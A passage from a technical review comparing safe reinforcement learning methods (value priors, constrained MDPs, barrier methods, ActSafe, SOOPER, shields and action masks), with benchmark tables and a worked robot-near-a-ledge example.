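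Papadopoulos and Vouros collected 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. They compared SafeQIL with ordinary soft actor-critic and with several methods that learn from demonstrations, including VICRL, which infers a distribution over possible constraints. The table gives the trained policies' average safety cost over three training runs, with the average reward in brackets.

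| Task | SafeQIL | Soft actor-critic | VICRL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 34.2 (5.3) | 49.2 (27.5) | 63.0 (21.9) | 0 (11.4) |
| Circle within boundaries | 29.3 (27.1) | 392.2 (58.8) | 5.5 (26.3) | 0 (24.3) |
| Press buttons | 70.1 (−3.8) | 299.3 (19.5) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 0 (14.1) |
| Push an object | 57.2 (−0.6) | 245.4 (1.5) | 55.8 (−9.1) | 0 (7.5) |

SafeQIL's cost was 30 to 92 per cent lower than soft actor-critic's, but it never approached the zero cost of the demonstrations, and its reward was negative on two tasks. Its cost on the button task also varied widely, averaging 70 with a standard deviation of 73.

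In a further test on the goal task, the average cost without the cap was 29.0, slightly lower than the full method's 34.2, and the reward was only a little lower. This casts doubt on how much the cap contributes. The standard deviation between runs rose from 2.7 to 14.0 without it, which Papadopoulos and Vouros take as evidence that the cap makes safety more consistent, but three runs are too few to be confident of that. The agent trains by acting in the environment, so it can violate constraints before its classifier and values become useful.

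In the robot example, a classifier trained on demonstrations would flag places where people did not go as possibly dangerous, replacing the designer's marks on particular state-action pairs. People might have avoided the ledge because it is dangerous and the ramp because it is out of their way, but the classifier does not distinguish between these reasons. A designer could use its output to choose which regions get a low prior mean, then check the important ones by hand before making their priors tight.

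### Starting from known-safe actions

Some dangers leave no safe way to learn. Suppose a robot must cross one of two bridges, and one will collapse, but it cannot tell which. Either way, it may lose all future reward, so no algorithm can guarantee that its regret will vanish. The agent can still aim for the highest expected return under its prior (Bayes-optimality). *computational complexity of rl with traps* notes that posterior sampling approaches this in polynomial time when there are no traps, meaning mistakes that cannot be undone. With traps, the calculation is NP-hard as the numbers of states and hypotheses grow, so no efficient general method is likely to exist.

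The expanding safety envelope is a proposal that tries to identify easier cases. The designer gives each hypothesis about the world its own set of state-action pairs known to be safe. If the hypothesis is true, none of these actions sacrifices long-run reward, and in every state the set contains at least one action that is optimal in the long run.

The agent starts by choosing at random among the actions that every hypothesis lists as safe. As it repeats them, it learns where they lead and rules out hypotheses that predicted something else. It can then also explore any actions that only the rejected hypotheses listed as dangerous. Exploration ends when the agent knows enough to act optimally or can make no further progress. The method fails if the agent reaches a state with no action that every remaining hypothesis lists as safe. For a given set of hypotheses, a computer can check efficiently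 in advance whether this will happen.

Suppose the robot has two hypotheses about the corner beside the ledge, that the floor there is dry or that it is wet. Inspecting the floor from a distance and taking the long route are safe under both hypotheses, but cutting the corner is safe only if the floor is dry. The robot therefore starts with the first two options, and can cut the corner once an inspection shows that the floor is dry. If it cannot inspect the floor, it keeps to the long route.

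Under the proposal, the agent should be optimistic only about uncertainty it can resolve with little loss, and pessimistic about uncertainty it can resolve only with a large loss. An agent with a value prior could follow a similar rule by using upper bounds for ordinary routes and expected values for marked pairs. A wide prior on the ledge would then no longer lead it to explore there.

The proposal has no general regret bound, and finding the most probable set of hypotheses for which it works may be difficult. It also requires the designer to supply the safe sets, which can be as much work as marking a forbidden region. But if the designer forgets to mark a ledge, an ordinary value prior allows the robot onto it, while the safety envelope keeps the robot off unless every remaining hypothesis lists the ledge as safe.

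## Cost limits, shields and action masks as alternatives

Assigning a low value to harm treats it as a loss of reward, so the agent weighs harm against reward. Other methods handle harm separately from reward, either by limiting how much harm the agent may cause on average or by blocking dangerous actions while it runs.

### A budget for harm

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It gives each state-action pair a cost as well as a reward. The agent then has to

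maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the policy's expected total reward, J_c is its expected total cost, and d is a budget that the designer chooses. If each visit to the forbidden region costs 1, the chance of any visit is at most d.

Suppose the robot slips onto the ledge on 5 per cent of its trips around the corner, and that a fall has a cost of 1 and ends its rewards. Cutting the corner is worth 0.9 × 8 × 0.95 = 6.84, against 5 for the long route. If the expected cost per trip is limited to 0.02, the best policy is to cut the corner on 40 per cent of trips, for an average value of 5.7. The designer has stated an acceptable risk without saying how much reward a fall is worth. But the best policy uses the whole limit, so the robot falls on one trip in fifty.

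Most programs solve the problem with a Lagrange multiplier λ. They maximise

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

and raise λ while the cost is over budget or lower it while the cost is under. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a paper on heating and cooling in buildings, sets this method beside a fixed penalty. The two rewards are identical when λ is 1, so the multiplier is a penalty that the program adjusts. It also limits only the average violation, not the violation at each step.

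For the robot, the two routes are equally good when λ is 1.84/0.05 = 36.8, which is equivalent to the ledge value of −41 found earlier for a 5 per cent slip. The robot switches completely from one route to the other at that point, as it does with a fixed penalty, so λ can oscillate without settling.

The separation therefore requires a second critic, which is a network that estimates future cost, and someone has to tune how quickly λ changes. *Position* (2025) argues that this extra work is worthwhile in deep learning generally. In two experiments, constraints added about 5 per cent or less to the training time of a single run, whereas finding a good penalty takes repeated runs. In one comparison at the same constraint level, the constrained method reached 84 per cent accuracy and the closest penalty reached 74 per cent. However, on another of the paper's test problems, the multiplier converged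 only with a damped update rule.

### LAMBDA and CERL

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As et al., 2022) combines a CMDP with a posterior over dynamics models. Its algorithm, LAMBDA, samples five models, simulates the policy in each, and keeps the highest estimate of reward and the highest estimate of cost. Optimism about reward encourages the agent to try promising behaviour, and pessimism about cost discourages it from relying on a model that misses a danger.

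As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six tasks from Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push a box among obstacles. A policy counted as safe if it stayed within a budget of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode on average. LAMBDA was the only method to end training within budget on all six tasks, although it failed to learn to push the box. It exceeded the budget earlier in training, and they left safety during learning as an open question.

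As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, addressed that question with CERL, which replaces the multiplier with a logarithmic barrier. In the notation above, the agent maximises

J_r(π) + η log(d − J_c(π))

where η sets the barrier's strength. The second term falls without limit as the cost approaches the budget, so an optimiser that starts with a safe policy and takes small enough steps never crosses the limit. On three Safety Gym tasks with extra obstacles, CERL stayed within budget throughout training. LAMBDA and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a standard model-free method, took about 1.5 million of their 5 million steps to get there. The researchers concede that the optimiser's assumptions are practically impossible to meet in full, and that many applications need safety in every state instead of on average.

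### ActSafe: expanding a set of safe policies

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) added a proof. The proof assumes that the designer can supply at least one safe policy, that the dynamics and costs are smooth, and that the model is calibrated with high probability.

ActSafe first ignores the task. Among the policies it considers safe, it follows the one whose imagined rollouts pass through the places where the model is least certain. The new data reduce the model's uncertainty, so the worst-case cost of each safe policy falls. A new policy π joins the safe set if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

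worst-case cost of π′ + D(π, π′) ≤ d

where D limits how much the expected cost can differ between the two. The robot would begin with the long route, learn how well its wheels grip, and gradually try routes closer to the corner. Once the set is large enough, ActSafe starts to maximise reward within it.

ActSafe's main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the algorithm runs has an expected cost within the budget, and after a finite number of episodes its reward is within ε of the best policy it can reach through safe policies. It cannot reach a better policy if unsafe policies separate that policy from the ones it can safely run. The theorem's bound on the number of episodes grows at least as fast as the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

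ActSafe incurred no costs in ten exploratory episodes on each of two small tasks, a pendulum and a cart with a pole. A version of ActSafe that relied on the average model and an exploration method without constraints both incurred costs, but both ended with a higher reward than ActSafe.

For Safety Gym, As and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks and CERL's barrier method. An untrained network cannot predict what is safe, so they first collected data for 200,000 steps without counting violations. After that, ActSafe incurred much lower costs than LAMBDA and CPO, with slightly lower returns than LAMBDA. When they replaced the barrier with a Lagrange multiplier, the agent no longer stayed within the cost budget throughout training.

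### SOOPER: falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, make fuller use of the safe starting policy. Their algorithm, SOOPER, begins with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data, which must meet the budget under every model that is plausible at the start. Before each real action, SOOPER calculates

Φ = cost so far + γᵗ × pessimistic future cost

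where t is the number of steps taken so far. The future cost is that of taking the proposed action and following the cautious policy afterwards, plus a charge for the model's uncertainty at each step. If Φ is below d, SOOPER takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy chooses instead.

The robot has a budget of 0.02 and the long route as its cautious policy. While its pessimistic estimate of the probability of a slip is 5 per cent, Φ is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, which is over the budget, so the robot stays away from the corner. If data from similar floors lower the estimate to 2 per cent, Φ falls to 0.018 and the robot can cut the corner.

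The agent trains on imagined rollouts without constraints. When an imagined action would trigger the cautious policy, the rollout ends, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would earn from there. This resembles a value prior, since actions that look too dangerous get a fixed, fairly low value, which for the robot would be about 5 instead of −20. The value can be this mild because the cautious policy takes over anyway, so the value only has to encourage the robot to find something better. SOOPER also adds a reward for visiting places where the model is uncertain.

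Under assumptions similar to ActSafe's, SOOPER keeps its expected cost within budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. Its total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, whereas ActSafe can perform arbitrarily badly during its first phase. SOOPER's theory requires resets between episodes.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose dynamics they changed after training the cautious policy. SOOPER stayed within budget on all five and did at least as well as any competitor that also stayed within budget. The competitors included two standard CMDP solvers, CRPO and a primal-dual method. On a real remote-controlled car that had to get past three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and stayed within budget throughout. When the researchers trained without ending imagined rollouts early, costs remained high on two tasks because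 the agent never learned that its choices were triggering the cautious policy.

### Taking actions away

An action mask lists the actions the agent may choose in its current state. A shield is a program that checks each action before the agent takes it, and blocks or replaces it if it is too dangerous. A mask that blocks only the marked state-action pairs needs no dynamics model, but it cannot detect an irrecoverable state.

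In one example from *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026), a simulated agent must bring someone water within two steps, but the water is poisoned. A mask that checks only for immediate harm allows the agent to wait, but after waiting it can only poison the person or miss the deadline. A mask that also checks for later harm allows only replacing the water. With this kind of mask, the agents caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, in a finite world with known transitions.

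Balogh also proves how large a penalty c must be to have the same effect as a mask when it is subtracted from the value of every forbidden action. If ordinary values can lie anywhere between −M and M, c must be greater than 2M. The robot's ordinary values span 10, so it would need a penalty of more than 10. If values have no upper limit, no finite penalty is enough, but a mask still works.

A shield needs a model of the dynamics to predict the effects of actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds an exact model of a grid world, calculates the risk of every state-action pair, and blocks those above a threshold of 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. On slippery ground beside lava, the shielded agent committed few violations at either threshold, while an agent without a shield kept falling into the lava throughout training.

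Real dynamics usually have to be estimated from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a shield can fail if it relies on a single best estimate of each transition probability. If an operator drives the robot around the corner 20 times without a slip, the observed slip rate is zero, but the 95 per cent upper confidence limit is 14 per cent. Bringing that limit below 2 per cent takes 149 trips without a slip. The paper's shield accounts for a range of probabilities, which keeps the agent safe with high confidence both during and after learning. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) similarly confines the agent to states it can certify as safe. Its limit on the number of exploratory steps grows with the number of states, so the method suits small environments best.

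*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) extends shielding to continuous motion with unknown dynamics. The designer supplies a simple backup controller and a region in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the learned policy acted once and the backup controller then took over. For each future step, it computes an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with a chosen probability. The learned policy may act only if every ellipsoid avoids the unsafe states and the last one lies inside the backup region.

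The designer can state the risk directly. A risk of 1 in 10,000 at each of 1,000 steps adds up to at most 10 per cent. The proof assumes a calibrated model and Gaussian predictions.

The table gives average returns at the end of training, with the probability of staying safe in brackets. PPO-Lagrangian is a model-free method with a Lagrange multiplier.

| Task | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
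| Balance a pole while moving | 30.7 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Mountain car with a wall | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Harder single-obstacle course | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

The shield had no safety violations at the end of training on any of the paper's ten tasks, though it had some early on, before the model was well calibrated. It had the advantage of a backup controller, which the other two methods lacked. On the hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted, and the return of 1,000 is just the reward for staying upright. The backup controller limits how useful a shield can be, and Goodall and Belardinelli describe finding large enough backup regions for complex robots as an open problem.

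### How a value prior compares

| Question | Value prior | Cost budget | Shield or mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the designer supply? | Forbidden pairs, a low value and a small variance | Costs and a budget, plus a safe policy if learning must be safe | Unsafe states or actions, plus dynamics or a backup controller to look ahead |
| What if the model misses a danger? | The agent may walk into it | The agent may walk into it | The shield may allow it |
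| Can evidence undo the constraint? | Yes, unless the prior excludes high values | It can lower the estimated risk, but not the stated costs | It can lower the estimated risk, but not unmark an action |
| Can the designer state a risk level? | No | Yes, as an average | Yes, if the shield estimates probabilities |

The methods above plan for the worst plausible model, which gives a cost budget or a shield some protection against model error. But, as with Infoprop, this doesn't help when every network in the ensemble makes the same mistake. A value prior can use the same pessimism, as it does in Thomas and colleagues' theorem, so this protection is not a strong reason to choose one approach over another.

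A thousand imagined crossings of the ledge, each worth 8, can overturn a Gaussian prior, but they don't change a cost that the designer has fixed. (LAMBDA and the practical version of SOOPER learn their cost functions from data, so wrong data could mislead them.) But a fixed cost or a mask, like a truncated prior, would keep the robot off a ramp marked by mistake until someone changed the program.

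A value prior is also simpler, because the agent has one objective and one set of values. It can use ordinary reinforcement learning software without a second critic, a multiplier or a program that checks every action. It doesn't need a safe policy to start from, but without one its first attempts aren't guaranteed to be safe.

Some evidence suggests that simple penalties can be enough. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk without tilting too far. With a well-chosen fixed penalty, the robot stayed within the limits throughout learning and tilted by less than 10 degrees. With no penalty, it tilted by more than 30 degrees and had an 85 per cent chance of breaking the limits. ActSafe also avoided violations on the pendulum and the cart through a large fixed penalty on any worst-case cost above the budget. According to *CSPO*, a finite penalty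 can match a constraint exactly only if it has a suitable non-smooth shape, such as one that starts abruptly at the budget, as ActSafe's does. A smooth quadratic penalty typically has to be infinitely large. SOOPER also beat the CMDP solvers by training on an ordinary objective, although it had a cautious policy to fall back on.

A badly chosen penalty can be worse than no penalty. In *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), agents had to collect data and then reach their final positions. They took an average of 106 steps with a large penalty for failure, 28 when the final positions were ignored, and 18 with a Lagrange multiplier.

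A designer can also combine the two approaches. In Goodall and Belardinelli's tests, the learned policy was still unsafe without its shield. Similarly, if a mask stops the robot from driving onto the ledge but the robot's imagined crossings are still worth 8, it may keep driving up to the edge and getting stuck. Giving the ledge a value of −20 in those rollouts would teach the robot to take the long route, and the mask would still block the move if that value ever rose.
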